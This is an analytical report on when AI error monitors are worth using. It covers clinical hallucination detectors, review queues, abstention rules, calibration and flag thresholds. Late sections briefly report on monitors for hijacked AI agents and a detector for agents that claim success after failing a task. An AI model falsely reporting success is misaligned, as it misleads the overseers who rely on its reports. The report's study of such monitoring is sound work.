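The bottom row uses the chance that five steps all succeed when each succeeds 80% of the time, as in the valve example. In that row, the monitor still detects 90% of the missed hazards, but in the 6% clinic it leads to only 9 extra repairs out of 45 misses. In the 1% clinic, its drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

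*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews in the US food-assistance programme and compared the effects of weaker detection and weaker correction. In the base case, the AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags. When staff reviewed only flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reached the target whichever figure was lowered to 60%. When staff also gave some unflagged cases an ordinary review, 25 reached it with weaker detection and 24 with weaker correction. Ordinary review can still find an error that the AI didn't flag, but a flagged case isn't reviewed again if the first reviewer fails to correct it.

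What a flag can achieve also depends on the remedies available when it arrives. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured this for simulated robot arms in *RESCUE* by returning to saved points in each run and trying different responses. In one setting the robot failed 66 times. In 14 of those runs, there was a point from which it still had roughly an even chance of success by simply carrying on. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also perform a scripted recovery move. An alarm after the last such point is correct but too late to save the attempt.

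They also calculated how often a detector can raise false alarms and still be worth using if every alarm makes the robot stop and start again. Even an ideal detector that spotted each failure immediately could raise false alarms on only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs before never intervening became the better choice. The limit is low because a failing run times out anyway, so stopping it early saves only some time, while a false alarm forces a reset and a new attempt. The real monitors passed conventional tests of detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons, but acting on their alarms was no better than ignoring them in all 15 comparisons of the two.

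The clinic can tolerate more false flags because missing a hazard is so much worse than doing a review. At a hazard rate of 6%, the monitor could flag up to 38% of the messages correctly labelled benign and still be worth using. At a rate of 1%, the limit is 6%, and the assumed monitor already flags 5%.

### When reviewers relax

The calculation so far covers only flagged outputs. Staff who trust a monitor may check unflagged outputs less carefully, which would lower their chance of catching an error there from r₀ to r₀′. If the monitor leaves U errors unflagged, the clinic has to subtract U × (r₀ − r₀′) × H from the total value of the flags to account for the extra errors staff miss.

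In the message example, the loss is small. The monitor leaves 4.5 missed hazards unflagged in the 6% clinic, and staff would have caught only a tenth of them. If they now catch none, the clinic loses value equal to 9 reviews, out of a total equal to 386. In the 1% clinic, the loss is 1.5 out of 12.

It can be much larger for a monitor with low sensitivity where people used to check carefully. The X-ray detector flagged only 10 of every 36 wrong sentences. Suppose radiologists without a detector would correct 40% of the errors, or about 14 of the 36. With the detector, they correct 70% of the flagged errors (7) but only 20% of the other 26 (5). They now correct 12 errors instead of 14, even though nearly three quarters of the detector's flags are right. U should also include errors that the monitor doesn't look for, such as omissions, if staff take the absence of a flag to mean that somebody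 has checked the whole summary.

Over a longer period, reviewers may lose the skill to check. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models this by adding up the evidence about a possible error from three sources:

I = I₀ + N × K + G

I₀ is baseline evidence, K is human skill applied over N inspection steps, and G is the precision of the automated checker (in the statistical sense of low noise, not the share of flags that are right). The chance of missing the error is Φ(a − b₀√I), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, b₀ is the size of the error, and a depends on the false-alarm rate the organisation accepts.

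Suppose, using invented numbers, that b₀ = 1, I₀ = 1, N × K = 4 and G = 9, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. While the checker works, losing all the human skill raises the chance of a miss from about 2% to 6%. If the checker breaks down and G falls to zero, the chance of a miss is 28% with the skill and 74% without it. An organisation that looks only at periods when the checker works will therefore undervalue its reviewers' skill.

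### Comparing the monitor with simpler policies

A positive net value means that reviewing flags is better than reviewing nothing. A clinic could also review every message that the model labelled benign, or review a random sample of them, as many as the monitor would have flagged. The table compares these policies using the same invented values, assuming that reviewers do equally well under each and leaving out any relaxation.

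| Policy | Reviews, 6% clinic | Missed hazards among them | Net value, 6% clinic | Net value, 1% clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Review flagged messages | 83 | 40 | +386 | +12 |
| Review a random sample of the same size | 83 | 4 | −64 | −67 |
| Review every "benign" message | 891 | 45 | −689 | −1,165 |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the last two policies, because reviewers who see no flag may be less suspicious and so spoil fewer correct labels. But even if they spoiled none, reading everything would lose 351 in the 6% clinic.

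The result depends much more on the choice of H = 20. Once the clinic has the monitor, reading the unflagged messages as well is worthwhile only if finding a missed hazard is worth more than about 420 reviews in the 6% clinic, or about 2,600 in the 1% clinic. If a review takes two minutes, 420 reviews take 14 hours. A clinic could reasonably spend that long to avoid missing one overdose or suicidal patient. In that case, it should read every message if it has the staff, and the monitor would still help it decide which to read first. If it has time for only 83 reviews, it will find about ten times as many missed hazards by reviewing flagged messages as by reviewing a random sample, whatever the value of H.

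Few hospitals can supply all the numbers in the break-even formula. Decision curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, reduces them to one. They wanted a measure of clinical value because accuracy alone does not determine whether a test is good enough to use, as *Decision analysis for the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (2008) explains. They also wanted the measure to be simpler than a full decision analysis.

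The threshold probability is the lowest chance of disease at which a doctor would act. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. The threshold is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so the doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Doctors can often state such a threshold directly. According to *Assessment of Diagnostic Technology*, many would start blood thinners if a patient had as little as a 5% to 10% chance of a clot in the lung.

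For a threshold probability t and n patients,

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Net benefit is measured in true positives, so a value of 0.07 is as good as finding 7 cases per 100 patients with no false positives.

For a monitor, a true positive is a flag on a real error, and t is the break-even precision, here about 11%. The 6% clinic gets 40.5 correct flags per 1,000 messages and subtracts 42.3 × 0.127 for the false ones, which leaves 35. The monitor is therefore as good as one that produced 35 correct flags and no false ones. In the 1% clinic the figure is 1.1. (Multiplying by 11, the net value of a correct flag in reviews, gives the 386 and 12 in the table.)

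A clinic that cannot settle on one threshold can check a range of them. The monitor is better than reviewing nothing when t is below the precision of its flags, and better than reviewing everything when t is above the share of unflagged messages that are hazardous. In the 6% clinic those limits are 49% and 0.6%, so the monitor is the best of these policies for almost any plausible threshold. In the 1% clinic they are 13% and 0.09%, so a manager there who would accept no more than five reviews per missed hazard (t = 20%) should not buy this monitor. Vickers and colleagues also describe subtracting a "test harm" from the net benefit, and this harm could include the loss from relaxed reviewers.

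The same reasoning applies to a choice between two monitors. In *The More the Better?* (2026), a team of language-model agents caught more defects in financial memos than a single agent but raised more false alarms. If defects affect a share q of the cells in a memo, the team is worth its extra false alarms only if

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm > ((1 − q) / q) × (rise in false-alarm rate / rise in share of defects caught)

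At the high defect rate of the test memos, the break-even cost of a miss was only 0.4 to 1.3 times that of a false alarm. With defects in 1% to 5% of cells, that ratio was roughly 10 to 60 times higher. At a 2% defect rate, the researchers tried ratios from 1 to 200, and the team never had the lowest cost. Taking the majority verdict of three runs had the lowest cost until a miss cost as much as 15 to 55 false alarms, depending on the model. The researchers counted false alarms by cell, which probably overstates the team's cost, but rarer defects would raise the break-even ratio however false alarms were counted.

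### Weighing errors by severity

So far H has been the same for every error, but in real notes some errors could kill a patient and others don't matter. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors check the 450 notes behind the error rates that Kahl and colleagues cite. GPT-4 wrote the notes from transcripts of mostly mock consultations. Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected.

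| | Errors | Major | Major errors per 100 notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 191 (1.47% of note sentences) | 84 (44%) | 19 |
| Omissions | 1,712 (3.45% of transcript sentences) | 286 (17%) | 64 |

A hallucination was much more likely than an omission to be major. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm, which is true of individual errors. Across all the notes, however, there were more than three major omissions for every major hallucination. The two percentages have different denominators, and transcripts contain almost four times as many sentences as notes. A monitor that can flag only hallucinations could have flagged at most 84 of the 370 major errors, or 23%.

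Severity also changes the break-even precision. Suppose correcting a major error is worth 20 reviews and correcting a minor one is worth one, with the other values as before. Correcting the average hallucination is then worth 9.4 reviews, and correcting the average omission 4.2. Flags on hallucinations are worthwhile if at least 23% of them are right, and flags on omissions if at least 48% are. A flag on a minor error is not worthwhile even if it is certain to be right, because it takes one review and gains the equivalent of 0.6 reviews.

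At these error rates, a detector needs high specificity. If the monitor from the message example checked Asgari and colleagues' notes sentence by sentence, 21% of its flags would mark real hallucinations, slightly too few to make it worth using. Raising its specificity from 95% to 98% would increase that share to 40%.

These rates combine 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, so they do not describe a finished product. One experiment produced 25 of the 84 major hallucinations. Of the two best versions, one made one major hallucination in 25 notes and the other made two. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which was developing the note-writing software.

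Published figures from elsewhere are a poor substitute for local ones. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites reported hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The example monitor's precision would be 21% at the lowest rate and 97% at the highest. The checklist also cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients, so a hospital will seldom find a value for H in the literature.

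Clinicians can't grade every output by hand, and *Beyond Accuracy* (Doshi, 2026) describes a program meant to measure severity automatically. It searches a model's reply for risky language, such as instructions to start or stop a drug, doses, advice to go to the emergency room, and mentions of high-risk drugs like insulin. It then adds up a weight for each phrase and adjusts the total for the reply's length. In a test with 200 invented patient questions, the largest of three small, old models gave treatment instructions in 31% of its replies, and the middle-sized one did so in 2.5%.

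The score doesn't depend on whether the advice is correct. "Go to the emergency room" counts as risky even for a patient who is having a heart attack. To use such a score in the break-even formula, a hospital would have to combine it with a detector's estimate of how likely the sentence is to be wrong. Even then, the score would give little weight to an error such as "severe aortic stenosis" in place of "moderate", because the phrase contains no instruction, dose or drug.

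## Choosing what to do with a flagged output

The calculations so far apply when somebody reviews every flagged output, but a hospital has other options. From least to most forceful, its software can log the flag, show it to the reader, require the reader to respond, escalate the case to someone else, or withhold the text. The choice determines who bears the burden of a false flag and what the patient gets in place of the original output.

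### Who pays for a false flag

Suppose a monitor flags the sentence about the aortic valve. If the software only logs the flag, the physician sees the same summary, with "severe" still in it. A false flag doesn't interrupt her and takes only a few minutes from whoever studies the log later, but a correct flag doesn't protect the patient. Logging makes most sense for a new monitor, because the hospital can find out how many flags are right before anyone has to act on them.

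Showing the flag, for example as a highlight, leaves the checking to the physician. The patient gets the original text, checked only as far as the physician's time allows. Because the physician can ignore a highlight, a false flag does little harm, but a correct one is also easy to miss.

The software can also block the note from being filed until she confirms, changes or deletes the sentence, much as some hospital alerts block an order. Every false flag then interrupts her and may delay the patient's note. If most flags are false, she may start pressing "confirm" without looking. That would be worse than having no monitor, because the record would wrongly show that a doctor had checked the sentence.

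Escalation passes the decision to a cardiologist, a pharmacist or a stronger model, so the patient gets a checked answer, but later. A false flag wastes the second reviewer's time and delays every patient whose case is behind it in the queue.

Withholding the sentence takes the least staff time. But if the flag is false, the physician doesn't see a true statement, and the patient bears the risk. Withholding also replaces a possible hallucination with a certain omission. In the notes that Asgari and colleagues checked, major omissions already outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. The loss is smaller if the software leaves a visible gap, such as "valve grade withheld, see heart ultrasound", so that the physician knows what to look up.

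The people who choose how to handle flagged outputs often don't bear the consequences. For example, a vendor that wants to avoid blame for errors has a reason to flag many outputs and leave doctors to check them.

### When to withhold

C. K. Chow worked out when a machine should decline to answer. He was studying machines that read printed characters, and he published the best-known form of his rule in 1970. Such a machine can either name a character or reject it and leave it to a clerk. If a wrong reading costs L, a rejection costs d and a correct reading costs nothing, the machine should reject the character whenever its chance of being wrong, q, satisfies

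q > d / L

For a medical summary, we can reuse the invented values from the message example. Correcting an error is worth 20 reviews, and 10% of errors are discovered anyway, so delivering an error causes an average loss equal to 18 reviews. Suppose a missing sentence causes a loss equal to 3 reviews, because the physician has to look the fact up or do without it. The software should then withhold any sentence with more than a 3/18 (17%) chance of being wrong.

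Suppose that, of 100 sentences, 70 each have a 2% chance of being wrong, 20 have a 15% chance and 10 have a 40% chance.

| Policy | Sentences delivered | Share of them correct | Total cost, in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver everything | 100 | 91.6% | 151 |
| Withhold the 10 riskiest | 90 | 95.1% | 109 |
| Withhold the 30 riskiest | 70 | 98.0% | 115 |
| Withhold the 10 riskiest, review the next 20 | 90 | 95.6% | 100 |

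Under Chow's rule, the second row is the best choice. Withholding 30 sentences produces the most accurate text but has a higher total loss, because 17 of the 20 additional sentences withheld are correct and the physician does not get to read them.

The last row adds human review as a third option. If reviewers correct 70% of the errors and spoil 10% of the correct sentences, as in the message example, review has the lowest expected loss for sentences with an error probability between about 11% and 29%. The lower limit is again the break-even precision. Above about 29%, withholding has a lower expected loss because reviewers would leave too many errors uncorrected.

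All of this requires the detector's probabilities to match actual error rates. If a detector assigns a 15% chance of error to sentences that are wrong 40% of the time, the software will deliver sentences that it should have withheld.

### Coverage and accuracy

Coverage is the share of outputs that the software still delivers. In the table, withholding more sentences lowers coverage from 100% to 70% and raises accuracy from 91.6% to 98.0%. Researchers plot accuracy against coverage for every possible threshold. A detector whose scores are unrelated to correctness produces a flat line, because it withholds correct and incorrect sentences at the same rate.

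In *From Attribution to Abstention*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured such curves for two small models that summarised radiology reports and conversations between doctors and patients. Their detector uses attention weights, the numbers that determine how much a model draws on each part of its input as it writes a word. The more the attention for a sentence is concentrated on one passage of the source, the higher the sentence's "groundedness" score. In one example, the lowest-scoring sentence in the summary said that the doctor had emphasised the need to investigate further, but the conversation contained nothing of the kind.

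For HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a model with extra medical training, withholding the least grounded 20% of the output raised the share of supported sentences from 61.7% to 72.6%. Withholding 40% raised it to 76.8%, and withholding 60% raised it to 80.4%. We can calculate from these figures what share of each successive portion was unsupported.

| Portion of the output, least grounded first | Unsupported or only partly supported |
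|---|---|
| First fifth | 82% |
| Second fifth | 40% |
| Third fifth | 30% |
| Last two fifths | 20% |

Withholding the first fifth of the sentences removes mostly unsupported ones, but it leaves 57% of the unsupported sentences in the text. Withholding the second fifth would remove three supported sentences for every two unsupported ones. With the costs from the previous example, Chow's rule would withhold most of what this model wrote, since about one sentence in five is unsupported even in the best-grounded portion, and a hospital would do better to use another model.

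The curve for Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, hardly rose. It started at 62.2%, levelled off at 64% to 65%, and dipped below its starting point when less than 20% of the output was left, so the sentences that the detector rated most highly were slightly worse than average. The detector's AUROC for this model was only 0.59, compared with 0.70 for a simple measure of how closely each sentence resembled the source. The 0.59 came from the best of six ways of combining the scores, and the other five scored between 0.39 and 0.52.

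Medical training may make a model's attention more informative, as Yan and colleagues suggest, but they compared only one model with that training and one without, and the two come from different generations of the Qwen family. They also used Claude Opus 4.6 to decide which sentences were supported. A hospital should measure the curve for its own model before it withholds anything, because the same detector can work on one model and fail on another.

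### Models that decline to answer

Developers can also train a model to decline when it doesn't know the answer, without a separate monitor. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions on many topics and reports how often each one guesses when it doesn't know. In October, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%, so newer models don't necessarily guess less.

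These percentages refer only to questions that the model failed to answer correctly. Combining them with accuracy gives a fuller picture. (The row for Claude is an inference from its overall score, which for both Gemini models equals the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.)

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Not answered | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96% |
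| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65 | about 17 | about 17 | about 79% |

Claude gave the most right answers and also the most wrong ones. As in Chow's rule, the best model depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Carbon gives 10 more right answers than Argon and about 2.5 more wrong ones, so Argon is better only if a wrong answer does at least four times as much harm as a right answer does good. Claude gives about 7 more right answers than Carbon and 13 more wrong ones, so it is better than Carbon only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.6 times as much harm as a right one does good. That might be true for brainstorming, but it is very unlikely for drug doses.

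Declining produces false flags too, when a model refuses questions it would have answered correctly. The published rates don't show how often this happened. The test also asks for facts from memory, but the valve error arose in summarising a chart, so a hospital can't use these rates to predict errors in its summaries.

### Deciding who should take the case

Chow's rule uses only the machine's chance of being wrong and assumes that handing a case over always costs the same. In practice, people find some cases as hard as the machine does. Learning to defer takes this into account. Developers collect past cases with the model's answer, a person's answer and the truth, and train the system to recognise the cases in which the person does better. If m is the model's chance of being wrong on a case, e is the expert's, H is the harm of an error and c is the cost of the expert's time, the system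 should hand the case over when

(m − e) × H > c

With H = 20 and c = 1, asking an expert is worthwhile only if the expert is at least five percentage points less likely to be wrong than the model. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being wrong about each of two findings. The first is a faint shadow on a poor X-ray, which a radiologist would misread 28% of the time. Asking her would gain almost nothing, and the patient probably needs a better X-ray. The second is a valve grade, which a nurse with the ultrasound report would get wrong only 2% of the time, so the nurse should check it. If a monitor gave both findings the same score, that score could not be used to decide which one to send to an expert.

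The drawback is that a hospital needs data on how people answered the same cases as the model, including cases where nobody suspected a problem. A system trained on one doctor's mistakes also may not suit the doctor on the next shift.

Reviewers also run out of time, and neither rule allows for that. At the clinic where 6% of messages describe a hazard, the monitor flagged 83 of every 1,000 messages. Suppose that 1,000 messages arrive each day and that one nurse has seven hours to review flags, at five minutes each. She can handle 84 a day, which looks like enough. But flags arrive unevenly and some take longer than others, so a queue forms. If arrivals and review times vary at random, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the long-run average wait:

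wait = average review time × u / (1 − u)

Here u is the share of the nurse's time spent on flags. With 60 flags a day, a message waits about 12 minutes. With 75 it waits about 42 minutes, and with 83 it waits nearly seven working hours, which is far too long for a message about an overdose. If the monitor's specificity were 90% instead of 95%, it would wrongly flag about 85 of the 846 harmless messages it checks each day, instead of 42. Adding the 40 correct flags makes about 125 a day, 41 more than the nurse can handle. The queue would keep growing, reaching about 820 messages after 20 working days.

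A clinic needs a rule for what happens when the review queue is full. It can start with the cases that have the highest expected harm, which is the chance of an error multiplied by its severity. It also has to decide in advance whether to hold unreviewed outputs or release them. If it releases an output that was escalated for review, the flag has only been logged for that patient.

### Sending people the disputed cases

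A second model can help choose which cases a reviewer should check. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* tested this on claims about European heart guidelines. GPT-5.4 used the same guideline passages to recheck 300 claims that the smaller GPT-4.1-mini had accepted, and it disputed 11. An internist then judged those 11 and 89 of the other 289 without seeing either model's verdict.

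Three of the 11 disputed claims were wrong (27%), compared with 2 of the 89 others (2.2%), so a disputed claim was about twelve times as likely to be wrong. The researchers call the 89 claims random, but they drew them only from claims GPT-5.4 had also accepted. With just 11 disputed claims, the true error rate could be anywhere from 10% to 57%, but even 10% is above the upper limit for undisputed claims (8%).

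If the internist's findings hold for all 300 claims, about 9 or 10 were wrong. A reviewer who checked only the 11 disputed claims, less than 4% of the total, would find about a third of the errors. The other two thirds are in claims that both models accepted. GPT-5.4 also wrote the original answers, so it may have been less likely to flag its own mistakes. A judge model from another developer might catch more.

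Agreement between the models is useful too. GPT-4.1-mini rejected 606 claims, of which 284 (47%) were true hallucinations. GPT-5.4 also rejected 383 of the 606, of which 234 (61%) were true hallucinations. A hospital that sent people only the claims both models rejected would have over a third fewer claims to review, but would miss 50 of the 284 hallucinations. That could be worthwhile for a clinic with a full review queue, unless every error matters.

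### One radiologist or two

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested routing by AI score and followed what happened to the patients. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to Sweden's usual screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by AI. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, and only those with a score of 10 went to two radiologists. The rest went to one.

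Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one.

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
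| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so the AI-supported method passed. But the interval ranges from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial did not prove the 12% cut in AusDoc's headline. The gain in sensitivity is better supported. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, radiologists also had 44% less screen-reading and detected 29% more cancers.

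This is encouraging for hospitals that want to concentrate scarce reviewers on the riskiest cases. However, a radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so a low score reduced checking but didn't eliminate it. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas, and the trial can't separate that help from the effect of the routing. Most importantly for hallucination monitors, the score estimated the chance that a woman had cancer. Ranking another system's outputs by their chance of being wrong may be harder.

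### The backlog in software security

A flagged security flaw needs at least two people, one to confirm it and one to repair it. In Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic's models search widely used software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic reports many of them to the people who maintain open-source programs.

In Anthropic's public ledger, Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers (Poireault, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). Anthropic (2026) reports 629 patched flaws. Its count includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while Garrity's includes only those with the status "fixed" in the ledger (KIberblick, *Glasswing*, 2026). KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain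 the harsh tone of its review.

The backlog is growing even by Anthropic's wider count. Openwall (2026), which hosts mailing lists on software security, preserves the figures from May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, about 21 reports went out each day, and maintainers patched about 3 flaws a day. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if no new reports arrived. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since patches take time and many of the reports are recent, but detection is clearly much faster than repair.

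Confirmation is also a bottleneck. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. One response was to skip the review. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had gone to maintainers without an outside firm checking them first, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. This shortens Anthropic's queue but leaves maintainers with more reports to check, including the false flags.

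The widely used data-transfer program curl shows how heavy that burden can be. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the curl project assessed 25 of 34 published reports, rejected 19 and confirmed six as low-severity flaws. Anthropic's dashboard gives a true positive rate of 94.2%, but that figure covers only findings that outside firms reviewed, and it counts as valid both duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. One project can't show that the overall rate is wrong, but it does show that a rate from reviewed findings can be a poor guide to unreviewed ones. In late October, curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws, which people now have to post publicly.

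Flags also lose value while they wait. Another 1,654 ledger entries turned out to be duplicates, and Garrity argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find and fix the flaw first. Better evidence may speed up fixes. KIberblick runs its own small scanning service, which checks each finding and sends maintainers a demonstration they can reproduce. It says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings, though this figure is unaudited and comes from a much smaller project. A medical monitor could similarly put the relevant line of the ultrasound report beside the flag.

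### Invented legal citations

A flag comes closest to being enough when a lawyer's AI tool cites a court case that doesn't exist. The lawyer can search a legal database for the case in about a minute. If it isn't there, she can delete the citation without misleading anyone or losing real support for her argument. She doesn't need to know what the model should have written, so it hardly matters that the detector can't correct the text.

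Lawyers keep filing invented citations. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, mentions a public tracker that had found 1,598 US court cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case, the penalty exceeded $110,000 for 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. These numbers deserve some caution, because the 4.2% rate in the article's title doesn't match the 11% that Artificial Analysis published in October. Since checking a citation takes little effort, a law firm could reasonably require lawyers to check every one, whether or not a monitor has flagged it.

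A database search for the case name is easy, but it only shows whether the case exists. A real case may not support the argument that the brief uses it for, or a quotation from it may be false, and somebody has to read the judgment to find these errors. Deleting an invented case isn't always harmless, because if it was the only authority for a point, the lawyer has to find another one or drop the point.

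The valve sentence is different because deleting it could hide a real disease. The patient has aortic stenosis whether it is moderate or severe, and a summary that leaves it out may be more dangerous than one with the wrong grade. The software could instead withhold the word "severe" and leave a note to check the ultrasound.

### Matching the response to the situation

| Situation | Response | What to watch for |
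|---|---|---|
| Nobody has measured how often the monitor is right | Log the flags | Patients get no protection yet |
| The reader can check the source in seconds | Show the flag beside the source passage | Busy readers may ignore it |
| An error could cause serious harm, and most flags are right | Require a response | Readers may confirm without checking |
| Someone else is much better placed to judge, and has time | Escalate to that person | Patients wait, so urgent cases need priority |
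| Two models disagree about a claim | Escalate the disputed claim | Both models may accept the same error |
| Flags arrive faster than people can review them | Review the highest expected harm first and raise the threshold | Someone must decide what happens to the rest |
| Deletion is safe, as with a citation to a case that doesn't exist | Withhold the text | Real cases can still be misquoted |
| Deletion would hide something important, as with a valve disease | Withhold only the doubtful detail and mark the gap | The reader still has to look it up |
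| The model has no source and may not know the answer | Use a model that declines | It may refuse questions that it could answer |

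## Setting the threshold and checking that flags mean what they say

Before a hospital can show or escalate a flag, someone has to choose the detector score at which a sentence is flagged. A high AUROC doesn't determine that threshold, because much of the area under the curve can come from thresholds that raise far more false alarms than anyone would tolerate.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested monitors that read the internal activations of AI agents. One had an AUROC of 0.957, but it caught only 64% of the cases it should have when false alarms were limited to 5%, and 74% when they were limited to 10%. The researchers had required 80% at both limits. They chose thresholds meant to keep false alarms within the limit on new data too, and this safety margin explains part of the shortfall. On one set of unfamiliar requests, a threshold chosen for the 5% limit produced only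 2.1% false alarms. Without the margin, another monitor caught 81%, but its false alarm rate was 11.4%, above the 10% limit.

Some scores have no usable threshold. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an offline assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that answers questions by looking up passages in clinical guidelines. A similarity score ranked relevant passages above irrelevant ones with an AUROC of 0.72, so Ren checked whether it could filter out the irrelevant ones. A loose cutoff kept 90% of the most useful passages, but only 26% of the passages it kept were that useful. A strict cutoff raised that share to 41% but lost three quarters of the most useful passages.

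### When errors are rarer than in the test

The drop in precision when errors are rarer than in the test set is easiest to see in odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = base rate / (1 − base rate) × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

The last fraction compares how often the detector flags wrong outputs with how often it flags correct ones. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested software that looks for invented references in scientific papers, and calculated that if 2% of references were invented, about 24 of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1 would be false, which implies a ratio of about 2. If half of the references were invented, as in some test sets, 67% of GPT-5.1's flags would be correct (its precision). A benchmark can still help a buyer choose between checkers, because the checker with the higher ratio has the higher precision at any base rate.

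The ratio depends on which correct outputs the test includes. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested software that looks for AI agents under an attacker's control. When 2% of runs were attacks, one detector had a precision of 12% if all the harmless runs were ordinary, and 4% if they were all hard to tell from attacks. A better detector, with an AUROC of 0.94, reached 24% when the harmless runs were a mix of both kinds. The researchers had set its threshold to catch 80% of attacks, but it caught 68% on new data. A medical monitor could similarly do well on routine statements but badly on a ward full of patients with rare but correctly recorded findings.

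The base rate can also change when a hospital replaces the model that writes the text. In their endoscopy comparison, Lawal and colleagues found that the share of wrong answers to the same questions ranged from 44% to 77% across five models. They recommend a threshold that catches 80% of hallucinations, but they don't report how many flags would be correct at that threshold.

When a hospital considers lowering the threshold, it should look at the precision of the extra flags. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes a detector for runs in which an AI agent reports success after failing at a task. Flagging 5% of runs caught 51% of these failures. Flagging 10% caught 72%, but half of those flags were false. These figures imply that about 71% of the flags in the first 5% were right, but only 29% of those in the second 5%. An organisation that needs 40% precision to break even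 might accept the lower threshold because half of all its flags are right, even though the extra flags fall below break-even.

### A probability for each flag, or a limit on missed errors

Developers can promise two different things about a monitor's scores. One is a calibrated probability for each sentence, meaning that about 30% of the sentences given a 30% chance of being wrong are wrong. Staff need this to compare a flag with the break-even precision or to apply Chow's rule. The other is a limit on how often an output reaches the reader with an unflagged error. A monitor can satisfy either promise while failing the other. If it flags every sentence, no error goes unflagged, but the flags carry no information. If 6% of sentences are wrong and it gives every sentence a 6% probability of being wrong, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help staff tell which sentences are wrong.

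*HalluScan* (2026) measures calibration by the expected calibration error (ECE). The researchers sort outputs into ten groups by stated probability, compare the stated and observed error rates in each group, and average the gaps according to group size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |observed error rate − average stated probability|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in group b and N is the total. The ECE can be small even when the high scores are badly calibrated. Suppose a detector gives 900 sentences a 2% chance of being wrong, and 18 of them are. It gives another 100 sentences a 70% chance, and 35 of them are wrong. The first group has no gap and the second has a gap of 35 percentage points, so the ECE is only 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.035, even though the flagged sentences are wrong half as often as the detector predicts. A hospital should therefore check calibration among the high scores separately.

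Calibration also breaks when the base rate changes. Basu and colleagues trained their probe on cases of which 36% were hazards, but only 6% of their real patient messages were hazards. If hazards and harmless messages otherwise look the same in both settings, the probe's odds have to be multiplied by the ratio of the two base-rate odds, (0.06/0.94) / (0.36/0.64), or about 0.11. A stated probability of 90% then corresponds to a true probability of about 50%, and a stated 50% to about 10%.

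### How to set a limit on missed errors

Conformal risk control sets a threshold that keeps an average error rate below a chosen limit. It works with any detector, even one whose scores are badly calibrated, because it uses the scores only to decide what to flag first. *CARE*, a June 2026 paper from Stanford and Google DeepMind, applies it to medical summaries.

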